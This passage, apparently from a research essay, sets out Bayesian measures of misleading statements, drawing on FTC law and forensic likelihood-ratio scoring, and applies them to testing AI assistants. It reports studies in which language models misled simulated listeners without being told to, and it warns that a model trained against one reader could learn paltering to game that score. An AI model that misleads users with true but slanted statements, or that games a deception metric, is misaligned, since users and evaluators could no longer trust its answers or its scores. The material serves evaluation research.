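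The FTC also excludes some readers. It quotes a 1963 decision under which an advertiser isn't liable for a misunderstanding that is unreasonable and confined to an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the audience, such as the belief that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the advertisement. It would judge an advertisement offering a cure to the terminally ill by its effect on an ordinary terminally ill person, and an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know.

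The policy statement gives no percentage for a significant minority. In a 1973 case about Firestone's tyre safety claims, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if the advertisement misled 15% of the buying public, or even 10%. The engine sentence, at 50%, and the garage sentence, at 20%, would exceed both figures.

The comparison is only approximate, because surveys in deception cases typically record what claim people took from an advertisement, whereas D measures how far their beliefs moved. A buyer who was already sure that the car was good might take a false claim from the engine sentence without changing their mind much. To estimate the share above 0.25 bits, a survey would have to compare the beliefs of people who read the sentence with those of similar people who didn't.

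In law, a practice is material, meaning its effect is large enough to matter, if it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do. This threshold is more closely tied to harm than a fixed number of bits.

The same FTC policy statement also cites decisions that considered the "average listener" or the typical buyer, and these tests can give a different result from the threshold. The engine sentence scores zero for the neutral reader, so a regulator who treated that reader as typical would find nothing wrong with it, even though it misleads half of all buyers.

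Two of the cases it cites show how much can depend on what consumers already believed. In *Peacock Buick* (1975), dealers sold late-model used cars at close to list price without revealing how previous owners had used them. The Commission held that this silence could mislead, because some buyers would assume that nobody had used the car in a way that might substantially reduce its value. In *Leonard Porter* (1976), the complaint was that shoppers in Alaska would take unmarked craft goods for the handmade work of Alaska Natives. The Commission dismissed it because nobody had shown that shoppers assumed this, and it would not infer their beliefs from looking at the goods.

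## How often a speaker can mislead, whatever the reader's prior

The threshold share measures how many readers one utterance misleads, but someone deciding whether to trust a speaker needs to know how many of the speaker's utterances mislead one reader. That number depends on the reader's prior when the effects are small, but for large effects it has a limit that holds for every prior, as long as the speaker talks the way the reader expects.

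### A limit on strongly misleading evidence

A speaker is predictable to a reader if, in the actual state, the speaker produces each utterance as often as the reader expects. Predictable speakers needn't be truthful. A referee who exaggerates as often as readers assume is predictable, and so is a predatory firefly whose victims know how often it fakes the flash.

Let L(u | s) be the likelihood of utterance u in state s. For a false state s, the true state t and any positive number k, every utterance with r(s) of at least k is at least k times as likely in s as in t. The probabilities of these utterances in s add up to at most 1, so their probabilities in t add up to at most 1/k. If the speaker is predictable, the chance of an utterance that favours s over the truth by k to 1 or more is therefore at most 1/k, which is 12.5% for k = 8.

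Pruss (2012) points out in *How likely am I to be misled?* that the likelihoodist Richard Royall proves this universal bound in his book *Statistical Evidence*. The engine sentence comes close to the limit. It favours "good" by 9 to 1, and the assistant says it of one bad car in ten, while the bound allows one in nine.

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain the bound through betting. Suppose a gambler pays $1 for a ticket that will be worth r(s) dollars after the speaker speaks. In the true state, the ticket's average value is the sum of L(u | t) × r(s) over all utterances. L(u | t) cancels, leaving the sum of L(u | s), which is 1. If the ticket were worth $8 with probability greater than 1/8, its average value would exceed $1.

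The same argument limits the misleadingness score D, which is the logarithm of the prior-weighted average of r. Each r averages 1 in the true state, so the weighted average does too. The chance that a predictable speaker misleads a reader by d bits or more is therefore at most 1/2^d, for every prior. At 3 bits, the reader's probability for the truth falls to one eighth of its earlier value, and the limit is again 12.5%.

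In a slightly tighter version, the reader's odds on the truth fall by a factor of k or more at most 1/k of the time. In Pruss's example, an experiment can lower the probability someone gives the truth from 1/2 to 1/10 or below at most 11% of the time, however it is designed.

The frequency of small losses has no such limit. Pruss imagines a machine that picks a number from 1 to 100. It picks 1 2% of the time and the other numbers equally often. The only rival hypothesis is that all the numbers are equally likely. Any number other than 1 is evidence for the rival, so a single run misleads the observer 98% of the time. But an observer who starts with a credence of 0.500 in the true hypothesis falls only to 0.497, and rises to 0.667 if the machine picks 1. If we counted misleading utterances and ignored how much each one misleads, we would rate this machine as highly misleading.

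### Right on average

A single utterance from a predictable speaker can leave a reader further from the truth, but the speaker's utterances can't do so on average. In *Posterior Probabilities*, Hart and Rinott (2020) describe Alice, who doesn't know the state and is waiting for a signal, and Carroll, who knows the state and wonders what Alice will believe afterwards. Alice expects her probability for the true state to stay the same on average, but Carroll expects it to rise, whatever Alice's prior, unless the signal is useless.

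By Bayes' rule, Alice's posterior for the truth divided by her prior equals L(u | t) divided by the average likelihood of u. Carroll gives the signal u probability L(u | t), and Alice gives it the average likelihood. So if a signal would double Alice's probability for the truth, Carroll thinks it twice as likely as she does. Carroll gives a higher probability than Alice does to every signal that would help her, and a lower probability to every signal that would mislead her.

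If the car is average, the optimist, whose prior is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), is in Alice's position.

| What the assistant does | Chance the optimist gives it | Actual chance | Optimist's probability for "average" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the engine sentence | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Stays silent | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The optimist expects the final probability to be 0.30, the same as the prior. Someone who knows that the car is average expects it to be 0.36. The sentence that misleads the optimist turns up less often than the optimist expects.

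Hart and Rinott credit the result for averages to a 2006 book by Mailath and Samuelson and a 2014 article by Francetich and Kreps, though none of the colleagues they asked had heard of the result. Hart and Rinott add the stronger statement about the whole range of possible posteriors.

D also averages zero or less, because the quantity inside the logarithm averages 1 in the true state and the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. For the optimist, the average is −0.13 bits. This bound holds for average cars alone, or for any other single state, whereas Braghieri's reassuring result about wrong priors averaged over good, average and bad cars together.

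It can fail for a coarser question. Suppose the car is average and the pessimist wants to know only whether it is good. The assistant says the engine sentence for half of all average cars. As before, the sentence lowers the pessimist's probability for the correct answer, "not good", from 0.90 to 0.70. Silence raises it to 0.99, so the probability afterwards averages 0.84. The assistant isn't predictable for this question, because the pessimist thinks that a car that isn't good is probably bad, and so expects to hear the engine sentence about such a car only 23% of the time.

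Hart and Rinott warn of this with an example in which an asset's price depends on the market's probability that the state is one of two good ones. A trader who knows only that the state is good should buy before the news, but a trader who also knows which of the two it is should sell.

### The best of ten facts

Both guarantees fail if the speaker chooses what to reveal and the reader doesn't allow for that choice. Suppose a seller has the results of ten independent tests on a bad car. A good car passes every test, and a bad car passes each one with probability 1/8, so a single pass favours "good" by 8 to 1.

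A seller who reports one test at random will report a pass 12.5% of the time, which is exactly Royall's limit. A seller who looks at all ten tests and reports a pass if there is one will have none to report only if the car fails all ten. The chance of that is (7/8)^10, or 26%, so this seller can show the buyer an 8-to-1 result 74% of the time.

| Tests to choose from | Chance of at least one pass |
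|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 93% |

The car is bad, but a buyer who starts undecided and thinks the seller picked the test at random lowers their probability of that from 0.50 to 0.11 after seeing a pass. If the seller has no pass to show, admitting a failure reveals that the car is bad. Even counting those cases, the buyer's probability that the car is bad averages only 0.34. The seller has misled the buyer on average as well as on most occasions, without saying anything false.

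If the buyer knows how the seller chose which result to report, the guarantees hold again. A seller with a good car always has a pass to report, and a seller with a bad one has a pass 74% of the time, so the reported pass favours "good" by only 1.36 to 1. The buyer's probability that the car is good drops to 0.42. Readers who expect persuasion, like many judges in the Stick Contest, make a similar correction. The guarantees would also hold if the seller reported all ten results. The buyer would then mistake a bad car for a good one only if it passed every test, which happens about one time in a billion.

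Choosing when to stop talking is much less harmful than choosing what to show. Chugg and colleagues describe a stronger form of the bound, due to Jean Ville, that covers a whole sequence of evidence. If the seller reveals the tests in a fixed order and may stop at any point, the chance that the combined evidence ever favours "good" by 8 to 1 or more is still at most 12.5%, provided the seller bases the decision to stop only on results the buyer has already seen. In the example, the first test has to be a pass, because a failure at any point rules out "good". Chugg and colleagues warn that the bound is no longer guaranteed if someone can look at several valid measures of evidence and stop at the largest.

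An abstract for a statistics talk at Vanderbilt University Medical Center recommends likelihood ratios partly because they seldom mislead, even when someone rigs a study to favour a hypothesis they prefer. This is true if they rig it by choosing when to stop collecting data, but not if they hide results.

The bound also gives an auditor a test that needs no prior. Suppose the auditor collects 100 independent statements about cars known to be bad, and uses readers' likelihoods to work out how strongly each statement favours "good". At most about 12 or 13 should reach 8 to 1. If 30 do, the chance that a predictable speaker was unlucky is below one in 10,000, so either the readers misjudge how the speaker talks about bad cars or the speaker is selecting which statements to make.

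### How forensic scientists score likelihood ratios

Forensic laboratories already run audits like this. Suppose an examiner compares glass fragments from a suspect's jacket with a broken window and reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the measurements if the fragments came from that window divided by their probability if the fragments came from another. The examiner leaves the prior odds to the court. The laboratory checks whether the method's ratios are trustworthy by applying it to pairs of samples whose origins it knows.

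The simplest score is the rate of misleading evidence, which consists of the share of same-source pairs with a likelihood ratio below 1 and the share of different-source pairs with a ratio above 1. Ramos, Gonzalez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *Information-theoretical assessment of the performance of likelihood ratio computation methods*, object that these rates don't measure the impact of misleading evidence. A ratio of 2 for the wrong side counts the same as a ratio of 1,000.

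The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, does take size into account. Brümmer and du Preez introduced it in 2006 for speaker recognition. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, define it in a form equivalent to

Cllr = ½ × [average of log2(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log2(1 + LR) over different-source pairs].

Each logarithm is the surprisal that the truth has for a reader who started at even odds and then applied the ratio. That surprisal was 1 bit before the reader applied the ratio, so Cllr is 1 plus the average D for an undecided reader. Perfect evidence scores 0, a method that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1, and a method that scores above 1 misleads undecided readers on average. A ratio of 2 in favor of the wrong side gives a surprisal of 1.58 bits, and a ratio of 100 gives 6.66 bits.

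Cllr values between 0 and 1 are hard to interpret. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated or partly automated systems, 80 of which reported a Cllr, and found no clear pattern in what counts as a good value. Values ran from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face comparison, partly because each group tested its system on different data. They also question whether a court should weigh the two kinds of error equally, as Cllr does.

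Cllr asks nobody for a prior, but only because it assumes even odds. Empirical cross-entropy removes that assumption by repeating the calculation for every prior. If O is the prior odds that the samples share a source, then

ECE = P(same) × average of log2(1 + 1/(LR × O)) + P(different) × average of log2(1 + LR × O),

with the averages over the same pairs as before. At O = 1 this is Cllr.

### Reading a curve across all priors

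Ramos and colleagues plot this quantity against the base-10 logarithm of the prior odds, so 0 on the horizontal axis means even odds and 1 means 10 to 1. The height is the number of bits of information that a reader with that prior still lacks, on average, after hearing the evidence. Lower is better. Each plot has three curves:

- The solid curve is the method under test.
- The dotted curve is a method that always reports a ratio of 1. It peaks at 1 bit for even odds, and is lower for readers who start out more certain.
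- The dashed curve shows how well the method would do if someone corrected its ratios to match the known answers while keeping their order.

The solid curve's height above the dotted one is the average D for a reader with that prior. Where the solid curve is higher, the reader would do better to ignore the evidence. The solid curve's height above the dashed one measures poor calibration, meaning ratios that overstate or understate the evidence. The height of the dashed curve itself is due to the method's limited ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

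The researchers' worked example uses 165 pieces of glass from car and building windows. They compared fragments from the same piece 165 times and fragments from different pieces 13,530 times, using three methods.

| Method | Chemical variables | Worse than no evidence when prior odds exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 3 | about 4 to 1 |
| Factorised | 7, modelled in small groups | about 2 to 1 |
| Full | 7, modelled together | 1 to 1 |

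A juror who already thinks it 90% likely that the fragments came from the window has prior odds of 9 to 1. On average, all three methods would leave this juror worse informed. The full method is of little use to anyone, because it does about as well as no evidence when a juror's prior odds are below even.

The reduced method was better even though it generally had higher rates of misleading evidence than the two methods with seven variables, because fewer of its errors were extreme. The seven-variable methods sometimes gave a tiny ratio to two fragments of the same glass, which most misleads a juror who was right to believe that the fragments matched. The researchers set a floor of one in a trillion on the ratios, and one same-source pair at that floor would add 0.12 bits to the curve at even odds.

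The dashed curves show that the seven-variable methods separated the pairs better, but these methods were poorly calibrated. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the database, which was too small for models with so many variables. They recommend methods that beat the dotted curve over a wide range of priors, because a laboratory seldom knows the court's prior.

### Whose likelihood ratio?

A likelihood ratio leaves the prior to the listener, but it still contains judgements by whoever calculated it. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that under Bayes' rule, jurors should multiply their prior odds by their own likelihood ratio, and that the rule doesn't justify using an expert's ratio instead.

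The two ratios can differ because "the glass came from another window", like "the car is not average", covers several possibilities that people may weight differently. They can also differ because experts choose different statistical models. Lund and Iyer reanalyse a textbook case with ten glass fragments from a window and five from a suspect. The textbook analysis uses a normal distribution for measurements within one pane. Lund and Iyer tried other distributions that also fitted data from 49 fragments of a single pane, and found that the choice could change the likelihood ratio substantially.

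They address this by arranging sets of assumptions in a lattice, from the most permissive to the most restrictive, and reporting the range of ratios that each set allows. They call the resulting stack of ranges an uncertainty pyramid. It represents uncertainty about likelihoods, much as a set of priors represents uncertainty about prior probabilities.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call Lund and Iyer's argument about substitution a straw man. They agree that jurors must use their own ratios, and say that nobody has recommended otherwise. The expert explains a ratio, the lawyers cross-examine, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies it. They add that a likelihood ratio describes someone's state of knowledge, so it has no true value that an expert could get wrong. They consider sensitivity analysis good practice, but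 say that it is already normal and that the choice of model often accounts for only a small part of the variation. They also had a practical worry, because someone raised Lund and Iyer's argument in an Australian case 11 days after it appeared.

Their best reply is that validation studies can show whether an expert's numbers are appropriate. If a method's ratios do better than the dotted curve on hundreds of known pairs, its modelling choices have passed a test that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. But this is evidence about the method's average performance. It doesn't show whether two reasonable models would agree about the five fragments in a particular case. Lund and Iyer's ranges are meant to show that, and a laboratory can report them alongside the validation results.

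For misleadingness, Lund and Iyer's first point is simply correct, since D has to use the reader's own likelihoods.

### From glass to statements

To draw such a curve for a speaker, a measurer needs many statements on questions with known answers, and the likelihood ratio a reader assigned to each statement. Unlike the output of a forensic method, a statement doesn't come with a ratio, so the measurer can ask readers for their odds before and after reading it and divide the second by the first. Morrison (2025), in a letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, comments on two proposals that address a similar gap by calculating likelihood ratios from the verbal categories examiners use for their conclusions. The same mathematics applies outside forensics, and *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers* separates the contributions of the prior and the likelihood ratio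 for classifiers in general.

Three things complicate applying the method to statements. First, the curve needs a question with two answers, so if a car can have one of three grades, each question a buyer might ask needs its own curve. A question that groups two grades under one answer can also have a likelihood ratio that depends on the buyer's prior. Second, readers' likelihoods may vary with their priors, in which case one set of ratios can't be used for every prior on the horizontal axis. Third, ECE weights the two answers by the reader's own prior, so it applies only to readers whose priors match how often each answer is true. For other readers, the measurer should plot the average D separately for each true answer.

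Suppose buyers think the seller with ten test results picks a test at random, and so treat a reported pass as 8-to-1 evidence. For an undecided buyer, the solid curve is at 1.25 bits, compared with 1 bit on the dotted curve for ignoring the seller. The solid curve stays above the dotted one for every buyer who thinks "good" is less than about ten and a half times as likely as "bad". The dashed curve is at 0.85 bits for the undecided buyer, because correcting the ratios replaces the 8 with 1.36. A buyer with a long enough record of the seller's past claims could make that correction without learning how many tests there were.

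## Testing AI outputs against more than one reader

The developer of an AI assistant wants to know whether it misleads people before they rely on it. Most existing tests don't help much with answers that are true but misleading. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 50 benchmarks for deception by language models. All 50 test whether a model makes things up, and nine test whether it leaves things out. Only three touch on statements that are true but misleading, and none focuses mainly on them. Shi and colleagues explain that testing such statements requires judging what the recipient would infer, and therefore a model of the reader.

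### A language model as the listener

Abdulhai and colleagues build such a reader in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. One language model plays a speaker with a goal, and another plays a listener who has no reason to be suspicious. In the four tasks, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players bargain over books, hats and balls. In the first three, the speaker knows the truth about five features, such as whether the house has a garage, and can report each one truthfully, lie about it or leave it out.

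A language model then estimates what the listener believes about each feature before and after the conversation. Write φ for the list of true answers, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and b for the listener's beliefs. The measure, called belief misalignment, is

(1/n) × [ distance from φ to b afterwards − distance from φ to b beforehand ],

where n is the number of times the speaker spoke, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all the features. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth.

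To see whether this matches what people mean by deception, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 annotators to rate 60 conversations, 15 from each task, on a five-point scale. They compared the ratings with five automatic measures.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Change in the listener's distance from the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Size of the change in the listener's beliefs, in any direction | 0.738 |
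| Deception count | Share of the speaker's turns that a model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of the speaker's turns that a model judges false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A model's rating of each turn from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

The two measures that track a listener did better than the three that judge the speaker's words. It is less certain which of the two listener measures is better, because with 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the score for deceptive regret.

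Models misled the listener even without instructions to deceive. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.20 on the house task, but the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.67. On the nutrition task, where the speaker has less to gain from deception, the same kind of training reduced a smaller Llama model's score from 0.44 to 0.13.

They then used belief misalignment as a penalty in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. On the house task, the trained model scored 0.11, which was 77.6% lower than the 0.49 scored by the standard instruction-trained model of the same size. Telling models to be truthful was much less effective, and one large model given this instruction scored 0.75. Training also lowered the seller's average task reward to 0.40, from 0.53 for the standard model, although rewards varied widely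 between conversations.

### Where a single prior enters

The formula subtracts the listener's starting distance from the truth, so the score depends on what the listener believed beforehand. In one charity conversation, the donor starts with wrong beliefs about two of the five features and ends with wrong beliefs about four, so the charity worker is responsible for a change of two. If the donor had started with five correct beliefs and still ended with four wrong ones, the change would have been four.

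A reader's prior can also reverse whether a message counts as misleading. Suppose a house has a garage but isn't quiet, and the seller's message triples the buyer's odds for each feature. If we represent the buyer's beliefs as probabilities, their distance from the truth is the probability the buyer gives to there being no garage plus the probability the buyer gives to the house being quiet.

| | Probability of "quiet" (false) | Probability of "garage" (true) | Change in distance |
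|---|---|---|---|
| First buyer | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.90 → 0.96 | +0.19 |
| Second buyer | 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.50 → 0.75 | −0.19 |

By belief misalignment, the message is misleading for the first buyer and informative for the second. By D, with the two features treated as independent, it misleads both buyers by 0.90 bits. The measures disagree because belief misalignment is measured in percentage points instead of bits.

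The house conversations include buyers with different starting beliefs and preferences, but the main results average over them, so one buyer's gain can cancel another's loss. Every listener also interprets the speaker in the same way. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate deception if a listener reacts too strongly to minor cues, and understate it if a sceptical listener resists changing their mind. They say their set-up avoids these problems because its listener is rational. That resolves the concern for the experiment, but an assistant's actual users will include both kinds of listener.

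They also kept the features independent, so the buyer can't infer one from another. This leaves out most paltering. Their example is a seller who truthfully says a house has many bathrooms, which leads a buyer to assume it also has many bedrooms. They excluded such cases because human annotators would have found them hard to judge reliably.

### Nine readers for each claim

Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, runs each claim past nine types of reader. The paper is a work in progress. It adds three limits to the rational speech act model:

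- Depth of reasoning. A reader may accept a claim at face value, ask why someone would say it, or also consider what the speaker wants them to think other people believe.
- Use of the prior. A reader under mental strain replaces a detailed prior with something closer to 50:50.
- Memory. A reader compares the claim with a limited number of similar ones, and vivid or often-repeated claims come to mind more easily.

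The model uses the variance of the nine posteriors to predict how much human annotators will disagree about the claim. The data come from LIAR, a set of 12,836 statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and MultiFC, which has 36,534 claims from 26 fact-checking sites.

Most of the reported results are for a different task, telling true claims from false ones. Madhyastha measures success by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random true claim above a random false one. On 5,000 claims from each dataset, a classifier using statistics from the nine readers scored 0.930 on LIAR and 0.840 on MultiFC. A simpler classifier, using features such as wording and source, scored 0.879 on MultiFC. It scored 1.000 on LIAR, but only because the speaker's record of past ratings revealed the answer. The nine readers' priors draw on the same record, so their score of 0.930 may be inflated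 too.

Readers who reasoned a little more sometimes did worse. On 427 LIAR statements that attribute a claim to someone, readers who took claims at face value had an average error of 0.450. Those who considered why someone would make the claim had an average error of 0.510, because they treated the attribution as weak support and didn't suspect deception. Those who reasoned most deeply had an average error of 0.340. A panel of only naive readers could therefore miss the people whom a claim misleads most.

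Madhyastha doesn't report how well the variance predicts disagreement between actual annotators. The paper proposes using labels such as "half-true" and "mixture" as signs of disagreement, but annotators can all agree that a claim is half true.

The nine readers also cover a narrow range of priors. If the base prior assigns a probability of 0.80 to a claim from a fully credible source, the most limited reader starts at 0.55 and the least limited at 0.79. No reader starts below 0.5, so none of them resembles the pessimistic car buyer.

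The variance of readers' posteriors doesn't measure how far a claim misleads them. Suppose two readers give a false claim probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, and reading it doubles the odds for both. They end at 0.33 and 0.89. Their disagreement has hardly changed, but the claim has misled both. An evaluation should therefore compare each reader's beliefs before and after the claim.

### Do language models update like Bayesian readers?

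Using a language model as a reader is risky if it doesn't revise its beliefs consistently. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models' beliefs change in line with the likelihoods they assign to pieces of evidence. In the ten models with detailed results, beliefs moved in the right direction 64% to 76% of the time, and the changes in log odds were typically less than half as large as Bayes' rule requires. With two states, even the best of these models would misjudge whether an utterance is misleading about a quarter of the time. Larger models were more consistent, but the study covered only models with at most about 15 billion parameters and no instruction training.

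Newer models can calculate posteriors almost exactly if they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior and exact likelihoods for eight fictional classes of protein, then showed them up to six experimental results. The models' posteriors were far from correct without reasoning and close to exact with it. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the correct posterior when it could run code, but invented simulation results when it couldn't.

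Getting a model to hold a particular prior is a separate problem. Filbry and colleagues found that when they asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of their 30 scenarios for almost every combination of model and test. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini's answers contradicted each other in only 10% of scenarios. In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis received 25 facts supporting it and 25 against it. The model's probability for the hypothesis dropped to 0.51, about what it would be without the prior. Combining the prior and the evidence by an explicit Bayesian calculation gave 0.74. Similarly, a model told to play an optimist may stop applying an optimist's prior as soon as it reads the answer.

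It is safer to ask for the likelihoods and calculate the posterior separately. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, provides a template. It asks a model for a prior, the likelihood of the evidence if a claim is true, the likelihood if it is false, and a posterior, then compares that posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives. Likelihood questions should specify the situation first, which removes the effect of the prior. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), which examines how models interpret odd-sounding sentences, points out that a model may reject a sentence only because the situation it describes is improbable.

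### Do simulated readers vary as much as people?

A model that follows Bayes' rule can still be a poor substitute for people if it starts from the wrong beliefs. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after they read Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each person from a profile with demographic and personality details.

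None of the models reproduced the participants' initial views. When given the real ones, five of the six showed no significant overall bias, though they still made errors about individuals. Their simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts, and the models mostly gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. Their rankings of which comments were convincing barely correlated with those of the people they simulated. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference.

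Other studies find similar problems. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that research consistently finds too little variation among simulated survey respondents. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) finds that models are more easily influenced by other people's opinions than humans are. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, 2026) reports that simulated respondents exaggerate the link between believing misinformation and sharing it.

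If the simulated readers' priors vary too little, the test can miss readers who are misled. For example, a panel of simulated buyers whose priors are all close to the neutral reader's would miss the optimists whom the engine sentence misleads.

Adding more simulated readers reduces random error but doesn't remove any bias they share. This limit applies even to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), which used 2,058 simulated personas to produce 5.7 million ratings of 2,778 claims. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which measures what readers learn from science news, bases its panel on human data instead. It groups human participants into clusters, samples simulated readers in the same proportions, and calibrates the simulated answers from before and after reading against people's answers. It also treats "I don't know" as a separate answer, which distinguishes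 ignorance from a false belief.

### A prior-robust evaluation, step by step

The following procedure combines the methods from earlier sections. It is a proposal, not an established protocol.

1. Choose the question and list the states before looking at the AI system's answer. Record which state is true.
2. Describe the answer coarsely enough that small differences in wording don't matter. For each state, ask readers how likely the assistant would be to give such an answer if that state held. Use people where possible, or a language model whose likelihoods match people's on a sample of answers. Keep the range of replies as well as the average.
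3. Divide each likelihood by the likelihood in the true state to get r.
4. Check for a prior-free verdict, which requires r to be above 1 in every false state or below 1 in every false state. Repeat the check for any coarser question that users are likely to have in mind.
5. If the verdict depends on the prior, survey people who haven't seen the answer. Calculate D for each prior, then report the range, the breakdown point and the share of readers misled.
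6. Repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible likelihoods.
7. Ask a separate group of people for their beliefs before and after reading the answer, and check whether they moved as predicted.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether a car model is any good, and it replies, "Most owners say they would buy one again." The reply is true, but the car is average. Let the likelihoods be 0.6 if the car is good, 0.4 if it is average and 0.1 if it is bad, so r is 1.5, 1 and 0.25.

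Whether the answer misleads a reader about the car's grade depends on the reader's prior, because r is above 1 for one false state and below 1 for the other. But if the user only wants to know whether the car is good, the answer misleads every unsure reader, since it is more likely for a good car than for a car of either other grade. If the user instead wants to know whether the car is bad, the answer informs every unsure reader.

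For the grade, suppose a survey finds three groups of users:

| Users | Share | Prior (good, average, bad) | Weighted average of r | D in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 40% | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.275 | +0.35 |
| Hopeful | 40% | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.10 | +0.14 |
| Wary | 20% | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.75 | −0.42 |

D ranges from −0.42 to +0.35 bits. The answer misleads 80% of users, and 40% of them by more than 0.25 bits. The users' average prior equals the hopeful users' prior, and with this as the base, the breakdown point is (1.10 − 1)/(1.10 − 0.25), or about 0.12. A verdict based on that prior alone would therefore be fragile, but the survey shows more definitely how many users the answer misleads.

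The size of the effect depends heavily on the likelihoods. If the likelihood for an average car could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45, the share of users misled remains 80%, but the share misled by more than 0.25 bits could be anything from 0% to 80%. An evaluator should report the share misled with more confidence than the share misled by more than 0.25 bits.

The developer can use the same method to compare drafts. Suppose the assistant adds, "but it needs about as many repairs as other cars", and the likelihoods for the whole answer are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Then r is 0.4 for good and 0.2 for bad. The longer answer informs every unsure reader and is less misleading than the original for all of them, so the developer can choose it without surveying readers' priors.

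### Training against one reader

A model trained to reduce one reader's misleadingness score may learn to inform only that reader. Suppose an assistant can describe an average car with either the engine sentence or the garage sentence. Training on the pessimist's score would favour the engine sentence, which misleads the optimist, while training on the optimist's score would favour the garage sentence, which misleads the pessimist. If the assistant could also say the full sentence, training on either reader's score would favour it, and both readers would benefit. The danger is greatest when no available answer is good for every reader, or when the training reader's score doesn't distinguish the good answer from the others.

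The training reader's likelihoods also matter. If that reader infers nothing beyond the stated facts, a model could improve its score by replacing lies with true but misleading statements (paltering).

The 77.6% reduction doesn't rule out this risk, because Abdulhai and colleagues tested their trained model on new conversations but scored it with the same kind of listener they had used in training.

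The closest evidence comes from research on helpfulness. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an assistant against different simulated users and tested them with 283 people. The copy trained against a language model playing a user earned higher rewards from that simulated user, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred a copy trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages 58% of the time. That copy also worked well with simulated users that weren't part of its training, while copies trained against role-playing models did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator.

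Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found in *MIMESIS* that simulated users can make an assistant look better than it is. The same assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with real users, but 82% to 84% when leading commercial models played the user. They built a more realistic simulator from human conversations and used it to train an assistant. They then tested this assistant with nine simulated users it hadn't encountered in training, and it did better with all nine than an assistant trained against GPT-5.5.

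These studies show that what a model learns from one simulated user may not carry over to other users, but they measure helpfulness and task success. Neither tests whether a model trained not to mislead one reader misleads others, so that remains a plausible prediction. To test it directly, researchers could train a model against one reader and then calculate D for people and simulated readers with different priors and likelihoods. If the prediction is right, D would fall for the training reader but stay the same or rise for some of the others.

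A developer could also penalise the largest r instead of one reader's D. The largest r sets the highest score any prior could produce, so this would remove the prior from the training signal. For an average car, the largest r is 1.8 for both the engine and garage sentences and 1 for the full sentence, so training would favour the full sentence. This would protect readers with unusual priors, but only if they shared the training reader's likelihoods. To protect readers who interpret the assistant differently, the developer would have to calculate r for several kinds of reader and penalise the largest value.
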